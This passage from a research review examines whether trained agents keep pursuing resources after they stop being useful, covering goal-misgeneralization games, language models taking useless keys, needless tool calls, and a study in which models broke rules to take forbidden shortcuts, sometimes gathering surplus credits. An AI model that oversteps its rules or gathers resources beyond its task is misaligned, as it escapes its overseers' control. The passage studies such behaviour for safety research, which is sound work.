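Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested whether people would give up earnings to keep options that were not worth having. Their computer game had three rooms, each behind a door, and players had a fixed number of clicks. A click inside a room paid a few cents, drawn at random, while a click on a door moved the player to that room and paid nothing. In one version, the doors of unused rooms shrank with every click and vanished after 15 unless the player clicked on them.

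In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and every room paid 3¢ on average. The most profitable plan was to stay in one room, although players did not know that at first. When the doors stayed open, people switched rooms 7.5 times on average and earned 8% less than the best plan would have paid. When doors could vanish, they switched 16.7 times and earned 14% less.

Some of this could be sensible caution, because a player who does not know which room is best has a reason to keep all three. In another experiment, the researchers let some players practise first and told others that the three rooms had equal averages. Both groups switched less than players who got neither, but the threat of losing a door increased switching by about the same amount in all three groups.

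In a further experiment, the rooms paid 2.5¢, 3¢ and 3.5¢ on average, and some players could bring back a vanished door for free, so they had no reason to keep it from vanishing. They still switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 when doors never vanished and 12.8 when they vanished for good. Charging 6¢ or 30¢ to bring a door back made no significant difference. Shin and Ariely conclude that players disliked seeing an option disappear more than they valued the flexibility it gave them. In a test of an agent, a gate that locks but can be reopened for free would separate these two motives in the same way.

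The evidence that players ignored the cost of switching is weaker. Shin and Ariely charged some players a penalty of 3¢ per switch. This raised the cost of switching by only about a third, because the payoffs they list for that experiment average 10¢ per click, though they write that it doubled the cost. The average number of switches fell from 10.8 to 6.7, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Players seem to have wanted both open doors and money, which looks more like a preference they weighed against its cost than a habit.

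The door game is weaker evidence about exploring. Players sometimes visited another room for a single click and came straight back, using two clicks that earned nothing and learning almost nothing. They did this 0.36 times per game when doors could vanish and 0.07 times when they could not, so most of these visits were probably attempts to save a door. A clean test of needless exploring would offer to sell people information that could not change any of their remaining decisions, and neither the chocolate experiment nor the door game did that.

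## What did game-playing agents do when a resource lost its use?

In two experiments, agents trained on simple video games kept gathering an item after it had stopped being useful. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to open chests with keys and then gave them more keys than chests, and the agents tended to collect all the keys anyway. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents to protect themselves from monsters with shields, and the agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Neither experiment is a full test for a residual drive, because the agents had a single goal throughout and received no description of it. Collecting extra keys also hurt performance so little that an agent with no drive might have collected many of them. Collecting extra shields probably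 hurt performance more, so it is better evidence of a drive.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues credit the idea for their game to Matthew Barnett, who proposed it in 2019. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up a key by stepping on it and opens a chest by stepping on it while holding a key, which uses up the key. Any key opens any chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward, so keys, like wood in the wood world, are only a means to get rewards.

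Barnett suggested training the agent in mazes with many chests and few keys. An agent that hunted only for keys would do well there, because it would run into a chest almost wherever it went. Testing it in mazes with many keys and few chests would then show whether it had learned to open chests or to collect keys. He compared this with calories, which were scarce for our ancestors and which many people still crave now that food is plentiful. He also proposed programming two agents by hand, one to collect keys and one to open chests, each as efficiently as possible, and checking which one the trained agent resembled.

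Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from one in Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the test keys were useless. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory, in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this instead of opening the remaining chests.

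Langosco and colleagues say the agents learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this may be easier to learn than the intended goal because agents pick up keys more often than they open chests. The other games in their paper, such as one where agents ran past a coin to the end of the level, do not involve a resource.

### What an extra key cost

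The agents' discount was 0.999 per step, so a ten-step detour for a useless key would reduce the discounted reward for the next chest by about 1%. In the wood world, a detour of only 4 steps reduced the blue square's discounted reward by 8%. An agent in the key game would have to delay a chest by about 83 steps to lose as much.

The detour loses so little reward that the game is almost useless for detecting a drive to collect keys. Suppose an agent chooses noisily, following the formula given earlier, with τ at 0.05 of a chest's reward. It would make the ten-step detour 45% of the time with no drive and 86% of the time with a λ of 0.10. Both agents would collect many surplus keys, so an experimenter who watched a few episodes could easily mistake one for the other.

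Training also did little to discourage agents from gathering all the keys before opening any chests, because they lost only about 2% of a chest's reward for every 20 steps of delay. When agents in the test collected every key before opening the last chest, they may just have been following the same order in a maze where it no longer made sense.

The agent lost much more by chasing the keys in the inventory display, because it gave up whole chests. It could not have collected those keys, though, so it was not trading chests for keys. The network also had no memory and received only one frame at a time, so after failing to reach a key in the display, it would get almost the same image again and tend to make the same move. Still, the episodes suggest that the agent responded to the sight of a key whether or not the key was useful.

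### Returns instead of keys

Langosco and colleagues did not report how many surplus keys the agents collected. Their numerical evidence is two curves of average return during training, which was much lower in the key-rich test mazes than in the chest-rich training mazes. An agent that wandered aimlessly would also get a low return, so the low return does not show that the agents were gathering keys.

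The two curves may not be comparable. The most chests an agent can open is the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. It can open four in a maze with four keys and eight chests but only three in a maze with six keys and three chests, so even a perfect agent would score lower in the second maze. Langosco and colleagues give the ratio of keys to chests but not the number of each, so some of the drop could come from there being fewer rewards to earn.

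They also did not run Barnett's two hand-programmed agents, which would have been useful for comparison. Even an agent with no drive to gather keys picks up some it does not need, because it cannot avoid a key that lies in a corridor on the way to a chest. The experimenter needs to know how many keys an efficient chest-opener would collect in the same maze, and to count only the keys beyond that number.

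It is also unclear how much the agents differed from one another. Langosco and colleagues write that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds, but they do not report results for each seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of another game from Langosco and colleagues' paper, in which an agent chooses between an object of the familiar colour and one of the familiar shape. They found that changing only the seed could change the agents' preference.

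Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that merely reacts. They compare how well an agent's path fits a range of possible goals with how well it fits a range of fixed rules that turn what the agent sees directly into a move. On artificial paths in a simple grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a direct walk to the wrong place was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. The method could help tell a drive for keys from a routine, but they did not apply it to the key game, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex environments.

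### The key game again in 2025

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game on a 13-by-13 grid and made returns comparable between training and test mazes. The training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either, so a lower return in the test mazes means that it opened fewer chests or took longer. An episode ends once the agent has opened every chest it can, or after 128 steps. An agent that spends too long on keys can run out of time, so collecting useless ones may reduce its return by more than the discount alone would.

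Agents trained only in chest-rich mazes did badly in key-rich ones, and the problem persisted until key-rich mazes made up about 10% of the training mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also report that, in the three games they studied, agents with this problem scored highly on a measure of the unintended goal. In the key game, agents score on this measure by collecting keys as well as opening chests, so aimless wandering is unlikely to explain their low returns.

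A reader of Barnett's proposal suggested that an agent that can see the whole maze might learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, a rule that would work just as well when keys are plentiful. The reader expected the effect to be more likely if the agent saw only a small area around itself. In the new version, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents saw the whole maze and still did badly.

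Abdel Sadek and colleagues' set-up includes something close to Barnett's efficient chest-opener. For each maze, a program compares 21,600 orders in which an agent could collect three keys and open three chests, and estimates the best possible return. The researchers used this estimate to choose training mazes where the agent fell far short of it. An experimenter studying residual drives could use the same routes to work out which keys an agent did not need and how many steps it spent on each.

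### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues' game starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14-by-14 grid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, it loses nothing, and the monster and the shield both disappear. Picking up a shield never earns a reward. The agent can carry up to ten shields, and it sees the whole grid and how many shields it has. The best strategy is therefore to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

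Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes and others on 100- or 200-step episodes, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short episodes rarely experienced a world without them. In the longer tests, agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless.

The agents trained for 25 steps kept collecting shields and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained for 200 steps. They still collected some apples, so Shah and colleagues place them between an agent that always prefers shields and one that prefers them only when monsters are present. Videos on the paper's companion website, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, show the same partial switch from shields to apples. The site labels the videos the researchers picked as good illustrations and also links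 to randomly selected ones.

This experiment includes the comparisons that the original key game lacked. Agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained for 200, and once the monsters were gone, both collected shields about as often as an agent that moved at random. That is roughly how often an agent would step on shields by accident, so accident does not explain the extra shields that the 25-step agents collected.

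An agent that collects a surplus shield gives up the apples it could have collected in that time. If it can reach an apple every six steps, a six-step detour for a shield loses it one apple, or a reward of 1. A ten-step detour for a key loses it about a hundredth of a chest's reward. Collecting a shield right beside the path to an apple loses it almost nothing, and Shah and colleagues did not vary the distances to find out when agents would stop collecting them. Their result shows that the agents gave up some apples for shields, but it does not provide an estimate of λ.

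The averages could also hide differences between agents. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents, each with a different seed, for each episode length. They discarded the best and worst performers, tested each of the other eight on 100 episodes, and reported the mean. An intermediate average could mean that all eight agents had a moderate preference for shields, or that some had a strong preference and the rest had none. An agent with an unusually strong preference for shields would also have collected few apples, so it may well have been discarded as the worst performer.

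Shah and colleagues do not claim that the agents wanted shields, only that their behaviour fitted a goal of collecting both apples and shields. They point out that the agents had enough information in training to learn the right lesson, since they ate some apples and were rewarded for each one but never for a shield. But agents that had rarely seen a grid without monsters may not have learned that shields are useless there. An agent that mistakenly expected shields to be useful would behave the same way as one with a drive to have them. An experimenter could at least rule out habit by starting the agent with the maximum of ten shields, like the full pack in the wood world.

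### How much adjusting it took

On the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, Maximilian Kaufmann asked how much "coaxing" the results had taken (*All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*). Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, replied from memory, warning that some details were probably wrong. He wrote that the team wanted from the start for the monster game to show agents that needed shields in short episodes and kept collecting them in longer ones. He said they had to change the game quite a bit to get relatively clean results.

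In one early version, the agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In the published game, each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. In another version, the agents moved almost at random, perhaps because apples and shields were so densely packed that planning a route helped little. Shah thought the team had probably solved this by using fewer items or a larger grid.

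These changes are less damaging than they might sound, because agents that cannot plan a route would fail any test of their drives, and agents that never need shields would have no reason to learn to collect them. The agents did not gather shields when running away worked, and formed the habit only after the designers made running away a worse option. A residual drive is presumably less likely to develop where agents have several good ways to reach their goals.

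Because of the adjustments, the experiment cannot show how common the effect is. The team was looking for an example, and Shah added that many of their other ideas never worked well enough to publish, though a test in which a language model asked needless questions worked immediately. Examples chosen this way can prove that agents sometimes keep gathering a useless resource, but the proportion of successes among them means little.

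Nobody appears to have published a replication of the monster game. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes an attempt to rebuild another of Shah and colleagues' games, in which an agent chops down trees faster than they can grow back. That agent is rewarded for every tree it chops, so the trees are its goal rather than a means to something else. Shah wrote that the team originally planned to put shields in this game too, but that the agents typically did not learn to collect them.

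Both sets of original results date from 2021 and 2022, and all of the agents were networks trained from scratch on a single game. Repeating the work with better measurements would take little computing power. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one graphics processor to train each agent, so a researcher could train dozens with different seeds, count the surplus keys each one collects, and move the keys further away until the agent stops collecting them.

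## What do language models do with useless keys and needless questions?

Language models sometimes gather things they have no use for, but how often depends heavily on the model and the thing. A small model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs on one kind of grid and 67% on another. In simulated office tasks, ten models used a permitted but pointless shortcut in one of 210 runs. An older model asked its user needless questions such as "What's 6?", and several recent ones call tools that cannot help them. The experimenters did not choose the goals these models were originally trained on, so these results cannot show that training made the models pursue a means for its own sake.

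### Three grids with a key

A language model learns to predict text, and its developers usually then train it to follow instructions. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download, a grid written as text, with one symbol for each square. On each turn the model received the whole grid and chose one move. In the prompt, or written instructions, they asked it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible and explained that keys unlock doors. They also told it on every turn whether it was carrying a key.

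In the first kind of grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent needed the key. In the second, the researchers removed the door but left the key. In the third, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. They ran the agent 100 times on each kind of grid. For the third kind, they paired each run with a run on the same grid without the key.

| Grid | Is the key useful? | Runs in which the agent took the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
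|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No door | No | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two paths, key on one | No | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| Two paths, no key | – | – | 75.5% |

The agent can fetch a key when it needs one to open a locked door. Without the door, it took the key much less often, so it was responding to whether the key was useful. But it still took the key about one time in six, and 75% of its wasted moves brought it closer to the key.

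The 75% is weaker evidence than it sounds because it describes only a small number of mistakes. More than 97% of the agent's moves on this grid were as good as any available. Some of the mistakes would also have led towards the key even if the agent had ignored it. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring an agent closer to any given square, and if the key lies in the opposite direction from the goal, nearly every wasted move does. A better test would compare the 75% with how often the agent strayed towards the same square when it was empty, but only the two-path grids had a version without the key.

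The key in the two-path grid is useless, but the agent loses no steps by taking it. An agent that picked a path at random would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the key in 67 or more of 100 runs. However, an agent indifferent to the key may still favour one path out of habit. The runs without the key could show this, through how often the agent took the same path. Arghal and colleagues instead report how much the paired runs overlapped. On average, 65.6% of the squares that the agent visited in either run appeared in both. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the key, because the model's choices are partly random and two runs on the same grid would also differ.

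They also conclude that the key lowered the agent's success rate, but the difference is only about four runs in 100, which could easily be chance. The agent failed in about a quarter of the runs even without the key, so these grids were hard for it.

The results for the two useless keys suggest a pull that is fairly strong when picking up the key takes no extra steps and weaker when it requires a detour. They can't be used to estimate λ, because the grids differed in other respects and the researchers did not vary the distance to the key. The model also receives no reward during the test, so an experimenter would have to measure the detour in extra steps and rely on the prompt's request for a short route to give the model a reason to avoid them.

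### What the model's activations add

An agent that walks towards a key may be trying to get it or may be lost. To investigate the second possibility, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers to decode the model's representation of the grid from its activations, the numbers its network computes while processing the text. For each square, a classifier guessed whether the activations represented a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent. It was right about 70% of the time. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two squares off.

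The researchers then worked out the best move on this blurred map and compared it with the model's move. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore come from a poor picture of the grid, and counting every wasted step as evidence of a competing aim would be overcounting.

This analysis cannot explain why the model went to the key, because the researchers trained the classifiers on plain grids without keys. They could add keys as another type of square and check whether the model's map includes them, but that would only show that the model had noticed the key. Evidence of a plan to fetch it would be more informative. Arghal and colleagues trained another classifier to predict the model's next ten moves. From the activations just before the model answered, it predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time,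 compared with 25% for guessing. But even at its best, it predicted the first five moves correctly in only about 7% of runs, so it would usually miss a plan to visit a key several steps away.

Finding information in a network's activations also doesn't show that the network uses it. When the researchers replaced the activations in a single layer with those from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved, the model's choice did not change in any of 456 attempts, but replacing them in all layers at once always changed it.

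They also tried grids in which the agent could see only nearby squares, as a test of needless exploring would require. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, went back over ground it had already covered and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also made the last two mistakes. An experimenter cannot tell needless exploring from bad exploring until the model can explore competently.

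### A permitted shortcut that does nothing

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested models on tasks that look more like office work than a game, such as keeping a service within its budget or saving the results of a long computation before a machine shuts down. Each of the seven tasks had an approved procedure and a shortcut. Depending on the task, the shortcut could bring extra resources, keep a machine running or preserve notes for later, and in most conditions the rules forbade it. Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight conditions, a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the simulated computer to see whether the model had taken the shortcut.

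The models took it in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table breaks these down by condition. Some of the counts are calculated from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Condition | Do the rules allow the shortcut? | Does it help with the task? | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Yes | 4 |
| Model knows it is monitored | No | Yes | 6 |
| Vague rules | Unclear | Yes | 14 |
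| Critical stakes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Critical stakes, described as existential | No | Yes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | Yes | Yes | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | Yes | No | 1 |
| Approved procedure blocked | No | Yes, essential | 37 |

Blocking the approved procedure had by far the largest effect. Breaking rules when nothing else will finish the job is a serious safety problem, but it isn't evidence of a residual drive, because the shortcut served the current goal.

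The two conditions that permitted the shortcut are more relevant. The models took it in 17 runs when it was useful and in one run when it was useless. The second condition is close to a useless probe, and its result supports the competence explanation. A model with a drive to gain spare resources or time for their own sake could have taken the shortcut without breaking a rule, and almost none did.

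The evidence is weaker than the 17-to-1 ratio suggests. Even when the shortcut was useful and permitted, the models took it in only 8% of runs, probably because the approved procedure usually worked. A model that tends to stick to approved procedures might have a mild liking for extra resources and never show it. The shortcut also took some effort, since the model had to issue extra commands to use it. With one case in 210 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%, even if we treat the runs as independent.

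The researchers also recorded only whether a model took the shortcut, not how much it took. In one run with vague rules, Gemini Flash reported that it had moved credits from elsewhere and now held 580 credits against a projected shortfall of 80. It may have just moved a round number. But the surplus is closer to what a test for resource gathering should measure, just as collecting surplus keys is more informative than collecting keys.

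Most of the shortcuts came from a few models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash took them in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while the other eight models averaged 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. Averaging over models would hide these differences, much as averaging over seeds can hide differences between agents trained from scratch.

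Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of the 86 cases with help from three language models, one of which was also among the ten tested. The review supported classing 83 cases as shortcuts aimed at completing the task, and the other three looked like errors by the scoring program. In 74 of the 83, the model had tried the approved procedure first. The researchers conclude that usefulness partly explains the behaviour, but that the behaviour alone doesn't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. They found no direct evidence of models planning strategically against their users.

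A small follow-up supports the same conclusion. The researchers reran the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks with the approved procedure blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The researchers then tried reminding the models to report obstacles, stating the rule in the prompt, and giving them an accepted way to report being stuck. Each of these changes reduced the number to 4 of 18. If the models were strongly attached to the resources themselves, a reminder would presumably have had less effect, although the models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The researchers found clear signs of such suspicion in 11 of the 1,680 runs, but they could not detect suspicions that the models did not express.

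### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues tested whether a model would ask needless questions, a way of gathering information rather than resources. They reasoned that if a task always requires a model to gather information, the model may come to value doing so for its own sake. The model they used was DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. They did not train it further, but put ten worked examples in its prompt. In each example, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6, and the computer asks for the two unknown values one at a time before answering.

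The researchers then gave Gopher new expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. With one or three unknowns, it generally asked for the missing values and then answered, although its arithmetic was sometimes wrong. With no unknowns, it still asked a question, even though the prompt had told it to provide the value once it knew all the variables. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked what 6 was, received the reply 6, and answered 8.

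This test is cleaner than the chocolate and door experiments in one respect, because the reply to "What's 6?" could not change anything the model did next. Gopher was also unlikely to be blindly copying the examples, because it asked a different number of questions from the two it had seen. Shah and colleagues describe its behaviour as following the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

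However, Gopher's prompt did not penalise extra questions, and the computer's first reply was a question in all ten examples, so the model had no reason to break the pattern. It was in much the same position as an agent that has two equally long routes and steps on a tree because it always has. A stricter test would state in the prompt that each question loses a point. It would also include some expressions with unknowns, to check that Gopher still asked when the answer was worth more than the point. If Gopher then stopped asking what 6 was, the original behaviour probably came from copying the format of the examples and not from a drive to gather information.

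Ten examples in a prompt also differ greatly from thousands of rewarded training episodes. They do not change the model's weights, so they cannot have created a lasting drive. They can still show how easily a model infers the wrong rule from examples in which information was always needed.

### Tools that cannot help

Many current models can call tools, such as calculators or databases, while answering a question. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues gave six models 500 questions that the models could almost always answer without help, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Each question came with a tool from the same subject that could not provide the answer, such as one for looking up astronomical data. The models were free to ignore the tool.

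| Model | Calls to the useless tool | Correct answers without the tool | Correct answers with it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.4% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7.8% | 99.4% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.4% | 99.6% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.0% | 99.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.0% | 94.8% | 38.0% |

GPT-OSS 20B often took the useless key but hardly ever called the useless tool, so its key-taking does not seem to be part of a general tendency to take whatever is available.

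The table also shows why a drop in performance is poor evidence of needless gathering. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 76 points while calling the tool in fewer than 8% of cases. Often it didn't call the tool but wrongly claimed that it could answer only the sort of question the tool was for. Grok called the tool twice as often and still answered every question correctly. An experimenter who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that Flash-Lite made more needless tool calls than Grok.

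Paturi and colleagues also tried asking each question right after the model had used the tool on a task where it was useful. If recent success encouraged a habit, calls should have increased, but they decreased in all six models, from 76% to 53% for Llama and from 16% to 3% for Grok. However, one successful call is far less practice than a drive would need to develop.

A needless tool call can also be a reasonable precaution by a model that underestimates its own ability. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models school mathematics problems that they could usually solve without tools. The models still called tools about 0.93 times per problem on average, almost as often as on problems they usually got wrong. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to models underestimating what they know. A model that wrongly doubts its arithmetic will use a calculator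 even if it has no drive to use one. Self-doubt is a less natural explanation for calls made when none of the available tools is relevant to the question. In that case, the strongest models still made a call about 20% of the time and open models about 38%.

Penalties reduce needless calls, but how an experimenter applies them matters. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts discouraging tool use reduced calls on hard tasks, where the tools were necessary, as well as on easy ones. A model that weighed each call's benefit against its drawbacks should have cut the useful calls last. An instruction to use fewer tools may therefore suppress calls in general, so the reduction may not measure how much the model values any of them.

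### What the training might have taught

Like the people in the chocolate experiment, language models come with associations that the experimenters did not control. They are trained on enormous amounts of text in which keys open doors and players who pick up keys make progress. Arghal and colleagues suggest that such associations sometimes override the goal in the prompt. This would explain why models are drawn to the key even if training never rewarded them for collecting keys. The prompt also explains what keys are for, so a model that gives more weight to that explanation than to the missing door may mistakenly treat the key as necessary.

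Whether taking a useless key is evidence of a residual drive depends on why the model takes it. A model may be imitating characters in stories, or it may mistakenly expect a door. Only a model that learned to value keys because they led to reward on many tasks would support the argument that training turns means into ends. Behaviour on the grid could be identical in all three cases. Replacing the key's label with a meaningless symbol and leaving out the explanation would show how much the model's tendency to take the key depends on the word, but not what caused any tendency that remained.

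The tool experiments are a partial exception, because some researchers set the reward themselves. Zeng and colleagues found that when training rewarded only correct answers, models' tool calls kept rising, eventually by 65%. When they also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 67% in a smaller model and 61% in a larger one, with no loss of accuracy. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) similarly reports that, in models that work with images, adding a training term that discouraged repeated calls cut them from 13.5% of all calls to 1.0%.

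This supports the first step of the argument about drives, that rewarding only results can strengthen a behaviour beyond its usefulness. It does not show that the models wanted to call tools. The tools did help on some problems, the models already had habits from earlier training, and the researchers measured the effect on the same kind of mathematics used in training. On this test, a model that had learned to call tools only for mathematics would do the same as one that had learned to call them for everything.

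## How does the mix of training goals change the result?

Training an agent on more goals can preserve a residual drive or remove it, depending on which goals the designers add. If every added goal needs wood, an agent that always fetches wood gets as much reward as one that checks its goal first. If some goals make fetching wood a waste of steps, the agent that always fetches it gets less reward, and training pushes it to check its goal first. In experiments on simple games, the share of such cases needed for this to work ranged from about 1% to about 10%, but every agent in those experiments had a single fixed goal.

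### What a drive loses in training

Suppose that gathering wood helps with a share p of the training goals, and that with the rest it is a useless 4-step detour, with a price of 0.08 as before. An agent that always gathers does as well as one that checks its goal whenever wood helps, and loses 0.08 whenever it does not. Its average loss per episode is

(1 − p) × 0.08

| Share of goals that need wood (p) | Average loss per episode | Wasted steps that would lose as much |
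|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 2 per episode |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 2 in every 5 episodes |
| 0.98 | 0.0016 | 2 in every 25 episodes |
| 1 | 0 | None |

At a p of 0.98, always gathering lowers the average return by no more than two needless steps every 25 episodes would. Most trained agents probably waste more steps than that, so a designer who looked only at the average return would not notice the drive. The training algorithm has more information than the average, because always gathering still lowers the return by 0.08 in each episode where wood is useless. Whether those episodes change the agent's behaviour depends on how many there are and how easily the network can tell them from the others.

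The formula does not include the number of training goals. If an agent were trained on a thousand goals, from rafts to furniture, and all of them needed wood, p would still be 1. Thorstad, like Ngo and colleagues, expects broader training to reduce unwanted goals, but it would reduce a drive to gather only if some of the added tasks made gathering wasteful.

The reward lost on a detour matters as well as the share of such goals. An agent with a λ of 0.05 that always takes the better option refuses a 4-step detour that would lose 0.08, so its drive loses it nothing in training, whatever p is. These goals discourage only drives with a λ above 0.08. To discourage weaker drives, the designer must place trees closer to the direct route, but then each needless visit loses less reward and gives the training algorithm less to learn from.

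### How rare is too rare?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this point. In some levels, which can be called separating levels, pursuing an unintended goal reduces the return on the intended one. Training never finds a perfect policy, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the share of separating levels is at most ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the unintended goal. This is because such a policy is perfect on all the other levels and loses at most 1 on each separating level, so its average loss is at most the share of separating levels.

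In the wood world, a drive to gather can survive a larger share of goals that punish it, because gathering loses only 0.08 on those goals and not the whole return. If training gets within 0.01 of the best average return, an agent that always gathers can survive as long as no more than 12.5% of the goals punish gathering. The theorem shows only that such an agent can survive. Experiments are needed to find out which of the acceptable policies a network learns.

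### Two per cent of the coins

The best-known experiment on this question used CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles from the left end of a level to a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they tested the agents with the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right end. The researchers then trained a series of agents, each with a different share of training levels in which the coin was in a random place.

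With random coins making up just 2% of training, agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often. A reader of an early version of the curve estimated that the rate fell by about a factor of three. Higher shares reduced it further. The same reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when their training included more random coins.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Even agents that had never trained with a randomly placed coin missed it less often than this baseline, so they may not have ignored it completely. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports a similar comparison. An agent trained with the coin always at the end got it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin was elsewhere, while a program that moved right and jumped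 at random got it in 55.50%. The gap is too large to be chance across that many levels, but it is small, and a skilled agent that ignored the coin might also do better than the program, which does nothing to avoid enemies.

In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin misses about 45% of randomly placed coins, so if 2% of levels have one, it loses about 0.009 of a coin per episode. In the wood world, at a p of 0.98, an agent that always gathers wood loses 0.0016 of the blue square's reward, less than a fifth as much. If gathering loses it 0.08 of the reward under each goal that punishes gathering, about 11% of its goals would have to do so for it to lose 0.009. A designer who relied on the CoinRun result and included only 2% of such goals might therefore find that too few.

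### Variety of the wrong kind

A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that variation in training does not always help. Agents trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze learned to go to that corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. However, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

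CoinRun agents needed less variety in training than maze agents. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. This may be because an agent loses more reward by running for the far wall in CoinRun, where it can jump over the coin, than by heading for the corner in the maze, where it gets close to the cheese and can find it with a short search.

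Goals can vary in the same two ways with wood, in how much they need and in whether they need any. Suppose that a stool needs one piece of wood, a ladder two and a raft three. The agent needs to read its goal only to decide how much wood to collect, so it can still start every episode by walking to the trees. If a goal needs no wood, that first walk is a mistake. Adding more goals that need different amounts of wood could produce an agent that gathers the right amount for every training goal but still visits a tree on the way to the blue square.

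### Why the share differs between games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of separating levels much more finely, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents on no separating levels and on only separating levels. They used the key game and two maze games. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, but a separating level can put it anywhere. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually sits on a dish, but a separating level puts them in different places. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first gets nothing.

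| Game | Unintended goal | Share of separating levels that largely prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| CoinRun | Run to the right-hand end | 2%, the smallest share tested above zero |
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% |

The average reward lost does not explain these differences by itself. A mouse that always goes to the corner usually gets no cheese on a separating level, so if these are 1% of levels, it loses almost 0.01 per episode. A CoinRun agent loses about the same amount when the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels. Yet the mouse kept going to the corner, while the CoinRun agent mostly learned to get the coin.

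What the agent can easily see also matters. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input is a stack of grids, six of which mark the dish's position and only one the cheese's. When the researchers marked the dish on a single grid, ordinary training worked fairly well even with very few separating levels. Each additional grid for the dish made the unintended goal more likely. The wood world has a similar imbalance, because the agent can see the trees on the grid but has to work out from the goal description that wood is useless.

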